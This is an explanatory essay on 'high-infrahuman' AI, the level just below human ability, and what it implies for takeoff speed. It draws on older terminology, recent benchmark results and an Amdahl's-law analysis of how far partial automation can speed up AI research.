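# High-infrahuman AI: the range just below human level and its bearing on takeoff speed

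## What "high-infrahuman" means and where the idea comes from

Infrahuman AI has general intelligence similar in kind to a human's but clearly weaker overall, even if it excels in some domains. High-infrahuman AI is at the top of that range. It does a great deal of useful work, possibly including work on AI, but its developers are still better at improving AI and contribute most of the improvement.

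The range just below human level matters mainly to the debate over how fast AI will advance. Many writers on AI expect machines to eventually pass human ability and then go far beyond it, but they disagree about whether this will take days, years or decades. Some of that disagreement is about how long AI will remain just below human level. It might stay there for a long time as an aid to human engineers, or it might improve so quickly that hardly anyone gets to use a system at that level. Most of the vocabulary comes from a small circle of writers active since the late 1990s, who have not always used it in the same way.

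### Takeoff and its speeds

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and takeoff speed is how quickly it happens. The start and end points are not precisely defined. The *AI Takeoff* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the debate, describes takeoff as starting at some threshold of capability, often human level, and ending with an AI that is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization.

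The usual division by speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) measures takeoff from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. These labels describe how long a takeoff lasts, not when it begins, so even a slow takeoff could begin next year. A takeoff of a few years is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but some researchers now call it slow because governments and companies would see it coming, and others call it fast because institutions would have too little time to adapt. Giving the number of years avoids this confusion.

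The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a lay introduction that loosely follows Bostrom's book, sets a lower starting point for takeoff, which runs from infrahuman through human to superhuman intelligence. It illustrates this with an invented intelligence scale that puts a "village idiot" at 60, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. If machines reach 60 in 2050 and gain two points a year, they reach 100 in 2070 and 200 in 2120, which is a slow takeoff. In the FAQ's moderate takeoff, by contrast, some machines show vaguely human-like abilities at the level of a young child by 2047. They are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065, but far smarter than Einstein in 2066.

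These numbers are made up and are not evidence about real machines, but they show how AI could stay below human level for a long time and still pass through the human range quickly. In the moderate story, AI spends about eighteen years somewhere between a child and a capable adult, then crosses the human range within a year or so. An argument about how long AI remains infrahuman therefore need not settle how fast it takes off, or vice versa.

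An older definition of hard takeoff can include both the rise to human level and the rise beyond it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), defined a hard takeoff as one in which a mind goes from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence" to strong transhumanity or superintelligence over days or hours. ("Transhuman" in these early texts means beyond human in general intelligence.) Because a hard takeoff in this sense may start from a prehuman mind, it could pass through the entire infrahuman range within hours, and the high-infrahuman period would then be too short to be worth naming.

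### Recursive self-improvement and seed AI

Most accounts of a quick takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI's improvements to AI make it better at finding further improvements. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's thesis of an "intelligence explosion". As Yudkowsky restates it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and so on until the machines vastly exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky takes the main unknown to be the return on cognitive reinvestment, roughly how much additional intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself.

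Many processes speed up as they grow without being recursive in this sense. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) draws the distinction by dividing a self-improving process into an improver and the content it improves. Human culture is his example of weak self-improvement. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the improver is the human brain, which has stayed essentially the same. Biological evolution working on genes has the same structure. Self-improvement is strong when gains in the content raise the intelligence of the improver itself, as they would for an AI that rewrites its own code.

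Yudkowsky concluded from this that, although human culture has grown exponentially, strong self-improvement might do worse than that in its early stages, when the improver is still very weak, and might do better in its later ones. The high-infrahuman range is about a mix of the two processes, in which a research group uses AI models to help build its next model. The staff and the models do the improving together, but only the models get better with each round.

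Yudkowsky defines a seed AI as one designed to understand and change its own workings, and so to improve itself recursively. The phrase dates from about 1998 or earlier, and it arose from the question of what happens around human level. The philosopher Max More had written that he had no doubt human-level AI would arrive, but that an immediate move from there to drastically superintelligent thinkers seemed doubtful. A mailing-list reply, *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, called this the best objection raised. It described an attempt to answer the objection by listing the relevant properties of a seed AI, which grew into a document called "Coding A Transhuman AI".

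Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, is the nearest thing to a working example in the early literature. It consisted almost entirely of heuristics, which were rules of thumb written as small pieces of code. Some heuristics spliced and altered others, including the ones that did the altering. Many of the altered heuristics crashed, and the program discarded them and kept running. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI, but noted that it had no general intelligence.

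Yudkowsky argues that a seed AI gains nothing from its design until it has some intelligence to apply, and that at first it would have to work on small parts of itself for which the programmers supply clear measures of success. He explicitly rejects the idea that self-improvement is an easy way to create AI. So even the theory that relies most on self-improvement includes a period in which the system has some intelligence, contributes to its own development, and still depends on people for most of its progress.

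### Tool-level, prehuman and infrahuman minds

The same text gives the word "infrahuman" its fullest definition. Yudkowsky announced the draft on a mailing list in April 2002, and the chapter came out in Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, one of the early collections on the subject. Part of it sorts AI systems by overall intelligence into three levels:

- Tool-level AI. The programmers specify its behaviour directly, or it learns within a single domain by means of learning algorithms that they fixed in advance.
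- Prehuman AI. Its intelligence is not a significant subset of human intelligence. It is nonetheless a system of interacting cognitive parts, some of which a person would recognise, and at least some of its behaviour is mind-like. A toaster oven is no "prehuman chef", but a general kitchen robot might be one.
- Infrahuman AI. Its intelligence has the same basic character as human intelligence overall but is substantially inferior. It may still excel in a few domains where it has senses or other built-in advantages that people lack.

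Infrahuman AI differs from human-level AI in degree and from prehuman AI in kind. A very capable system could still be prehuman if what it does is too unlike human thought.

Yudkowsky's practical test for the infrahuman level is whether people talking to the AI recognise a mind on the other end. He excludes any AI that lacks even a primitive ability to communicate with other minds and model them, and that cannot be taught to do so. The test is easy to apply but not very strong, because the result depends on who is talking to the AI and what they are inclined to see. A fluent program might pass with a listener who would change his mind after watching it attempt a week's work. The test also cannot identify the top of the range, since a system just good enough to count as infrahuman and a system on the verge of human ability would both pass.

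Yudkowsky ended the list at infrahuman and declined to define a human-equivalent level because he thought no AI would stay there. He wrote that infrahuman and transhuman AI are both plausible as durable entities, but human-equivalent AI is not. Although his work is one of the main sources of the case for a quick passage through human level, he allowed that AI might remain below that level for a good while.

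The chapter also has a separate list for the relative contributions of people and AI to the AI's improvement. Keeping that list apart from the levels of overall intelligence was sensible, because a cleverer system won't necessarily carry out more of its own development. A moderately clever system that runs in a million copies might do more of the work than a cleverer one that runs slowly.

### Ability relative to the operators

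Some years later, Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* used several of the same words for a different scale. It rates an AI's ability within one domain, relative to the people who program or operate the AI. Most of the examples come from computer chess. Arbital was an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. LessWrong now carries the same text.

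| Level | Ability compared with the operators | Dated example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that they cannot do | Chess in 1966, against a human master |
| Infrahuman | Definitely weaker, but capable of some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses; better at some things, worse at others | Chess in 1991 on a home computer, against a strong amateur |
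| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent humans | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to its performance | Chess, roughly, in 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above human ability, in a domain that leaves room for it | Go in 2017, first signs |
| Optimal | Perfect play | Checkers in 2007 |

The five-year gaps from infrahuman to par-human and from par-human to high-human are a poor measure of how fast chess programs improved, because the opponent changes. The examples for 1966 and 1986 are against a master, while the one for 1991 is against a strong amateur, with the program running on a home computer. The table supports only a rough timeline, in which chess programs were weaker than masters for at least twenty years, took about ten more to play like exceptional humans, and took roughly another decade to win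 every time. The evidence for the 2016 entry is also thin. It concerns "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, and the claim that such teams were starting to lose to programs playing alone is marked on Arbital with a request for a citation.

The levels do not always come in this order. Anyone can learn perfect tic-tac-toe in a few minutes, so optimal play in that game is not superhuman. In a rich domain, an AI could play well enough to shock human masters and still occasionally make a move that they can see is wrong. It would then be strongly superhuman but not efficient.

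The scale compares an AI with its operators because its purpose is to mark where safety problems begin. The operators of a strictly infrahuman system should expect no surprises from its tactics. An infrahuman system may surprise them with a particular tactic, but not with its overall performance. Once the system is par-human, they can no longer count on winning a contest against it.

Yudkowsky's three levels apply to whole minds, while the Arbital scale measures ability in a particular domain, so the same machine can rate very differently on the two. A pocket calculator is strongly superhuman in the speed of its arithmetic but tool-level at best as a mind. Arbital ratings also depend on who the machine is compared with, so a chess program that is par-human relative to an amateur may be infrahuman relative to a master. To interpret a claim that a system is "superhuman" or "infrahuman", readers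 need to know which scale the writer is using and, for the Arbital scale, the domain and the people used for comparison.

Arbital suggests treating general intelligence as a sort of superdomain, in which a machine can be infrahuman or superhuman. No living species is a clear example of an infrahuman general intelligence, and the gap between chimpanzees and humans seems large. But AI could develop along a different path and pass through levels that no animal occupies.

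This is also part of the reason to avoid the phrase "human-level AI". People use it as a synonym for general intelligence, but narrow programs have reached human level in many single domains, and a general intelligence could be below human level. "Human-equivalent" is worse, since it suggests a machine with a human balance of skills, about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. AI abilities are too uneven for that, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single linear scale of intelligence altogether. "Par-human" at least allows for this unevenness, because it means better than humans at some things and worse at others.

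### The compound and its neighbours

"High-infrahuman" has no settled definition; here it means the top of the infrahuman range. The idea of a mind like a human's in kind but weaker overall comes from the 2002 levels. The comparison with the operators comes from the Arbital scale, and is applied here to one domain, the improvement of AI. A high-infrahuman system may be better than its builders at chess, translation and recalling case law, but it has to be worse than they are at making better AI.

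The earlier definitions do not quite leave room for an infrahuman AI just below human level. In the 2001 glossary, Yudkowsky used "infrahuman" for a fairly mature AI, capable of general cognition, that is still "not in the vicinity of human intelligence". He used "near-human" for an AI slightly below or above human level, or one with a mixture of transhuman and infrahuman abilities, and he expected such AIs to exist very briefly, if at all, under a hard takeoff. The 2002 levels drop the near-human category but still require an infrahuman AI to be "substantially inferior". Neither text gives a measurable boundary. Comparing the AI with its builders at the work of improving AI is more useful for judging takeoff speed, because who contributes most of the improvement determines whether development still runs at the speed of human research.

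"High-infrahuman" is different from "high-human", which on the Arbital scale describes a system that matches exceptionally competent people. The par-human level lies between high-human and infrahuman. In chess, the infrahuman example dates from 1986 and the high-human example from about ten years later.

The closest relative in the literature may be a term that never caught on. Hall, in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI* (2007), names stages of AI with Greek prepositions. Hypohuman AI is below the human range, which in Hall's view covered most AI at the time. Epihuman AI is just above the range of individual people, and his picture of it is the ten smartest people one knows, without their egos, copied a hundred times and set to work on one project. Hyperhuman AI is like a thousand epihuman AIs in tight integration. (His "parahuman", which looks like "par-human",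 refers to AI built around how people work and interact, at any level of ability.)

Diahuman AI, from the Greek for "through" or "across", is the stage between hypohuman and epihuman AI, in which AI capabilities cross the range of human intelligence. Hall uses the word primarily for a phase of development and only by extension for individual systems. He accepts that the phase has fuzzy edges, because AI had already passed the human range in some abilities, such as chess, but had not reached it in others, such as reading and writing. He thought AI was just entering the phase when he wrote, because some people, like the AIs of the time, do not learn well and can do only simple jobs they have been trained for. In the core of the phase, machines would learn for themselves, and by its end they would also decide what they need to learn.

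A high-infrahuman system would fall within Hall's diahuman phase, somewhere before the end. "Diahuman" implies that human level is a broad band that AI takes time to cross, whereas "infrahuman" and "superhuman" suggest two sides of a line. Hall expected rapid self-improvement only well above this band. He thought an epihuman AI could improve itself about as fast as the AI researchers of his day were improving AI, and that only hyperhuman AI would do so significantly faster than people could. He thought diahuman AI would be valuable and would draw money and attention to the field, but would not significantly affect the human condition unless the phase lasted so long that falling hardware prices made human-equivalent robots very cheap compared with human labour. He assumed that AI would probably have moved beyond this phase by then.

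## Which abilities place a system just below human level

Calling a system "just below human level" assumes that minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, and many accounts of takeoff assume this too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve showing an intelligence explosion needs intelligence on its vertical axis, and that if minds cannot be ranked this way, whatever is growing exponentially is something other than intelligence.

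AI systems are hard to rank in this way. In 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-5.6 Sol and said it had "autonomously post-trained" a smaller version, meaning that Sol had carried out the later stages of the smaller model's training by itself. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, contrasts this with Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation that most people learn quickly. Whether Sol was above or below human level depends on how much weight one gives each of these abilities.

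### Three yardsticks

One way to place a system is by its average ability across many tasks. Another is by its weakest necessary ability, since a worker who cannot do an essential part of a job cannot do the job. The definition of "high-infrahuman" uses a third yardstick, the system's ability at AI research and development (AI R&D) compared with that of its builders. The three can give very different answers for the same system. Here are the scores of an imaginary one, on a scale where a skilled professional scores 1:

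| Ability | Score |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 10 |
| Translating | 4 |
| Writing code | 2 |
| Judging whether a result is sound | 0.5 |
| Choosing which experiment to run | 0.4 |

The plain average is 3.4, well above human level. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, is less affected by the one huge score and comes to 1.7. If the last two abilities count for 35% each and the other three for 10% each, the geometric mean falls to 0.9, which puts the same system slightly below human level.

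The system's weakest ability, choosing experiments, scores 0.4, but this matters only in jobs that require it, and translation does not. The "weakest necessary ability" can therefore be identified only for a particular job. Even then, a list of the abilities that people need can be misleading, because machines often do the same job in another way. For example, the first chess programs to beat grandmasters probably did so without grandmaster-level positional judgement, by searching through far more moves than their opponents.

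Ability at AI R&D is easier to define, at least in principle, because one can give the system and its builders the same problem, computing power and time, and see which produces the better AI. The imaginary system writes code twice as well as a professional, but it often runs the wrong experiments and accepts doubtful results. Working alone, it would probably make less progress than its builders. If so, it would be infrahuman at improving AI despite being superhuman on average.

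Of the three, ability at AI R&D bears most directly on takeoff speed. An AI that doubled every lawyer's output but could not improve a training run would speed up AI progress only indirectly, by bringing in money for more chips and researchers, as any profitable product does. An AI that was better than its developers at making AI could speed up its own improvement, even if it knew no law. Average ability is a better guide to how much of the economy AI could affect.

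### Why programming ability might come first

Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2002. He pictured a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and wrote that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface. He compared such abilities in AI to the central squares in chess.

He also gave a reason to expect strong programming ability early. He thought people are not very good programmers because their ancestors never had to program. He likened a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex, who has to draw one pixel at a time. An AI could have what he called a codic modality, a built-in sense that would process code as the visual system processes scenes. It might then program better than people before it matched them in general intelligence.

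Today's language models learned to program from very large amounts of written code, not through a purpose-built sense of this kind. The conclusion that programming could be more advanced than other abilities does not depend on which mechanism a system uses.

The argument also falls short because programming is only part of AI R&D. A model could write flawless code for an experiment that was not worth running. Yudkowsky himself noted that an AI able to invent new algorithms might not invent better ones than its programmers. He thought this would depend on each side's skill and the effort each put into the problem.

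### Attempts and prices

Yudkowsky illustrated the importance of effort with the optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and adjusts them to run faster. An expert might beat the compiler by hand on a short stretch of critical code. But compilers do nearly all of this work, because they are fast and immune to boredom, and programmers have better uses for their time. A system can therefore contribute more to a task than people do, even if it is less skilled at it.

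Any rating of an AI's ability therefore also needs to include how much effort or money the result took. The best-known example is from December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 took ARC-AGI-1, a set of static visual puzzles and an earlier test in the same series. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two settings. In the first, o3 made six attempts at each of 100 private puzzles and scored 75.7%, at an estimated cost of $2,680, or about $27 a puzzle. In the second, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and used 172 times as much computing power. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, gave the score in the second setting as 87.5% in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). The extra computing power roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong.

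ARC Prize first estimated that o3's expensive setting, with its extra attempts, cost about $3,000 a puzzle, and some months later thought it might have cost $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. Even the result from the cheaper setting was a large advance, since by Chollet's account earlier GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. But an equal score would not have meant equal ability, because a person who solves 87.5% of such puzzles does not try each one a thousand times.

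The price soon fell. Alberto reports that by the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, at negligible cost per task. An expensive success can therefore be an early sign that the same ability will soon be cheap.

Cost matters for takeoff because laboratories have budgets. If an AI can do an hour of a researcher's work for $30,000, the laboratory will keep the researcher. If the price falls to $3, the laboratory can run thousands of copies, and AI's share of the work can rise sharply without any new ability. Repeated attempts help only when there is some way to pick out the good ones. In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes do this cheaply, but in AI research, checking a result may require another training run. A thousand attempts at designing a better model could then require a thousand training runs.

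### What GPT-6 Astra's scores settle

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, in September 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that it scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two figures for its score on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%.

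The difference between the two is the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can keep using earlier work. Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

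More reasoning did help in the Standard harness, and it made the test cheaper. Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer actions. o3's higher score, by contrast, had cost far more than its lower one.

Astra's score of 62.7% depends partly on how many actions it took, so it does not mean that Astra failed more than a third of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring rule used when the test came out in March 2026. The baseline for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. On each level, the AI's score is the square of the ratio of the baseline player's actions to the AI's, capped at 100%. If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. Under this rule, an AI that finished every level but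 took about 26% more actions than the baseline player would score about 63%.

The right harness depends on the purpose. The fair comparison between Astra and Sol uses their scores on the Standard harness, 62.7% and 7.8% respectively. Astra's higher score is more informative for judging what a laboratory could do with it, since the laboratory would let it remember its own reasoning.

Some harnesses are still unacceptable. With a hand-crafted harness, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because much of the intelligence was in the harness. Chollet's rule, as given in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, excludes harnesses made for the test but accepts general-purpose settings available to all customers, so Astra's 99.9% counts under it.

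Developers may also train their models on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, far ahead of other models at the time. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it only tied with two of those models, and it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Ning's view that this pattern fits training on the genre, though the test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Similar doubts could apply to Astra or any other model whose developers had time to study the format.

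Even with these doubts, the scores mean it is no longer plausible that AI cannot solve research-level mathematics problems or learn an unfamiliar game without instructions. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, about six months before Astra's results, every leading model that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. Given how quickly this changed, an argument that AI will remain below human level because of a particular weakness may soon be outdated.

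The scores do not show whether Astra is better than OpenAI's researchers at improving AI. FrontierMath supplies problems with definite answers, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and goals, even if the player has to discover them. Researchers have to decide which problem is worth months of work, often with no clear sign of whether they have succeeded. ARC Prize acknowledges that its test lacks the open-endedness of the real world and does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize is still exploring how a future test could measure recursive self-improvement.

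The two ARC-AGI-3 scores also do not establish whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is based on performance at economically valuable work. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of such work (EconoTimes, 2026).

### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to try to assign a system an overall level of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, equally plausible model that gave a very different result.

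Published rankings behave much as they predict. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several tests into one Intelligence Index. In early September 2026, according to TNW, Astra scored 61 on it, level with Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, despite Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3. The firm then changed the tests. On version 5 of the index, Astra scored 57, eight points ahead of Fable 5.1 at 49, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 59, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

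Rankings also differ between individual tests. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* reports Google's own figures for another new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Argon beat Astra by 68.9% to 63.1% on the Vals Index, which measures knowledge work, but lost by 55.0% to 65.5% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering test. The software test is probably more relevant to takeoff, although it too covers only part of AI R&D.

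Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities and failures in ways people do not expect. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. They argue that such errors do not prove a general lack of intelligence in AI, just as optical illusions do not prove it in humans. A high score on an IQ test is equally weak evidence of broad ability in a machine. They also repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect a recognisably humanlike AI to appear before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

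Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the humans in this comparison are specialists in what evolution required of them, and seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with ordinary chess software. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

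The takeoff debate depends little on whether human intelligence is general. People build AI either way, and a machine could be better or worse than they are at building it. Goldfeder and colleagues propose instead to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. This does matter to the debate, because AI research keeps changing and a system that had mastered only last year's methods would soon fall behind its builders.

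Another objection, which is correct, is that human level is the wrong threshold for danger. An AI could break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon while still being worse than people at most other things. It could also speed up research considerably before it could replace researchers. "Infrahuman" should therefore never be taken to mean "safe". But where to set a safety threshold is a separate question from how fast takeoff would be.

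Most of these criticisms do not apply to a scale that measures only the ability to improve AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem comes from having to weigh countless goals and environments against one another. Fixing the goal as better AI and the environment as a laboratory with a given budget removes most of that problem, and their own definition allows the comparison. Their warning about generalising from one test still applies, so the only good evidence of a system's place on this scale is its performance at AI R&D itself.

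Some of the difficulty remains, because "better AI" also needs a measure. If the measure is a composite index, the choice of tests matters again. A narrower measure would be the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. On that measure, a system might be better than its builders at making existing methods more efficient but worse at inventing new ones. There would then be no single answer to whether it was weaker than its builders at improving AI, and "par-human" would describe it better than "high-infrahuman".

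## Why progress below human level may be limited by engineering

An AI can do much of the work of improving AI without determining how fast AI improves. People may still have to choose the experiments, wait for the results and decide whether to trust them. If those steps take up most of the time, a faster or smarter AI speeds up progress only slightly. Progress is then engineering-limited, meaning that its pace depends on people, experiments, computing power and testing, and hardly at all on the AI's intelligence.

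### Yudkowsky's four stages of development

Besides his levels of overall intelligence, Yudkowsky drew up a list in 2002 of how much programmers and AI each contribute to the AI's improvement. It has four stages, which he called epochs:

1. The AI can do no more for its own code than an optimizing compiler could. It makes no design improvements, and a programmer who works with it is not noticeably more effective than one with an ordinary compiler.
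2. The AI understands a handful of its components and can improve them, but the programmers contribute far more. Very occasionally, a major improvement by the programmers triggers a further one by the AI. The AI's work on itself is a useful sign of progress but does not significantly speed up development.
3. The AI's contribution is significant, but development is "strongly" programmer-dominated. The AI may have taken over a good part of the work, and may even depend on its own programming skill to keep functioning. Overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity.
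4. The AI's contribution is significant, and development is "weakly" programmer-dominated. The AI and the programmers make roughly the same kind of improvements, but the programmers are better at it. Alternatively, they have more time to think, because there are many of them or because the AI is slow.

Under strong domination, the AI might write and run every experiment in a laboratory while people supply all the ideas worth testing. Under weak domination, the AI also has ideas worth testing, though fewer or worse ones than people have. A high-infrahuman system fits best under weak domination, or late in the period of strong domination.

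The alternative Yudkowsky allowed for weak domination matters more now than it did in 2002. If programmers lead only because they outnumber the AI or because it runs slowly, a laboratory could end their lead by buying more chips, without changing the AI's design. More chips may not help much if the programmers lead because they have better ideas.

Yudkowsky ended the list there. He wrote that the obvious next stages were for the AI to contribute about as much as people and then more, but that AI researchers generally treated such matters as taboo.

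### Why early self-improvement adds little

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting people to dominate for so long starts with how an AI improves its own parts. If an AI has improved one of its parts and someone later makes the AI more intelligent, it may be able to improve that part again. But this second improvement need not lead to a third, and its size depends on how much of the AI is the AI's own work.

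Suppose the programmers make an AI 10% better, and the AI is responsible for a twentieth of its own design. If it can improve that twentieth in proportion, it adds about half a percent. Another round adds a fortieth of a percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the AI's own work barely changes the total. Yudkowsky concluded that, in the early stages, the programmers probably dominate the combined process of programmer improvement and self-improvement entirely. This is why he denied that an unintelligent core could bootstrap itself (build up its intelligence by repeated self-improvement), though he thought an intelligent core might achieve a great deal this way.

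Another list in the same chapter describes the limits on a weak self-improving AI at successive stages. At first it has a few fixed routines, applies them everywhere they fit, and stops. With more sophisticated methods it can search for improvements, but each further gain takes far more computing power, and it can find only limited kinds of improvement. Later it can always find plenty of small improvements, but only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. In the last stage, its own improvements sometimes make it intelligent enough to do so. An AI could spend years improving itself in the stage before the last and still depend on people for every important advance.

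Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI made of separate parts that it could inspect and rewrite. Today's leading systems are neural networks whose abilities come from training, so an AI usually cannot make itself much more intelligent by editing a few lines of code. It can suggest a better training method, write the software or prepare the data, but someone then has to train a new model. His conclusion still applies to these systems, but now mainly because the rest of the work takes time and money.

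### How much partial automation speeds up a project

A formula from computer engineering gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. It is called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, and engineers use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Let *f* be the automation share, the fraction of the original working time that AI can take over, and let *s* be how many times faster the AI does that work. The whole project then speeds up by:

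speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI takes over 80 days of work in a 100-day project and does it ten times as fast, that part takes 8 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the whole project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast.

| Automation share | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
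| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The last column gives the maximum speedup, 1/(1 − *f*). At an automation share of 0.8, even an infinitely fast AI cannot make the project more than five times faster, because people still need 20 days to do their part. Making the AI faster soon stops helping unless it also takes over more kinds of work.

The ceiling rises slowly at first and then very steeply. It goes from 1 to 5 as AI moves from doing none of the work to doing 80% of it, and from 5 to 100 as AI moves from 80% to 99%. Engineering could therefore hold back progress for most of the time that AI is below human level, and stop doing so over a fairly small final stretch. The length of that stretch depends on how fast the automated share grows, which the formula doesn't specify. Going from 80% to 99% would take 19 years at one percentage point a year,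 but almost no time if a single new model made the whole jump.

The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another. A laboratory with several projects can overlap them, with people working on one project while AI works on the next. In the example, people need 20 days for each project and AI needs 8, so the laboratory could finish a project every 20 days and reach the full fivefold speed-up with an AI only ten times as fast. Overlapping brings a laboratory closer to the ceiling, but the ceiling rises only if each project requires less human work.

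### Why the share of code is not the automation share

In the formula, *f* is a share of the time that the original work took. Companies often report what percentage of their code AI writes, but that percentage doesn't measure *f*.

If we measure by share of code, compilers had almost fully automated programming before most of today's programmers were born, but people still had to decide what the programs should do. A system that contributed only what a compiler does would be in the first of Yudkowsky's stages.

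Suppose researchers at a laboratory spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 90% of the lines. Those are probably the routine lines, so suppose they used to take 60% of the coding time. The automation share is then 60% of 30%, or 18%. Even if the AI wrote its lines instantly, the laboratory would be only 1.2 times faster.

AI's share of code can also rise without saving anyone time. If AI makes code easy to produce, people will ask for software they would never have bothered to write, such as a tool to use once and throw away. This extra software may well be useful, and it increases AI's share of the code, but it replaces none of the work people were already doing.

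The error can also go in the opposite direction. An AI that wrote no code but correctly predicted which planned experiments would fail might save researchers months.

### What holds up the rest

The remaining work includes jobs that outsiders seldom think of. Newman (2025), a software entrepreneur, lists several in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, his critique of a forecast of very fast AI progress. They include collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, testing for safety and trying out models informally to see how they behave. Newman expects the list to grow, since teaching a model law or medicine may require its own data and experts. Each job may be small, but together they could keep the automation share well below 1. He also notes that nobody seems to have published a full list of the work involved in making a new model, so people outside the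 laboratories can't estimate the share with much confidence.

The larger limits are experiments, computing power, research judgement and the checking of the AI's work. Better AI affects each of them differently.

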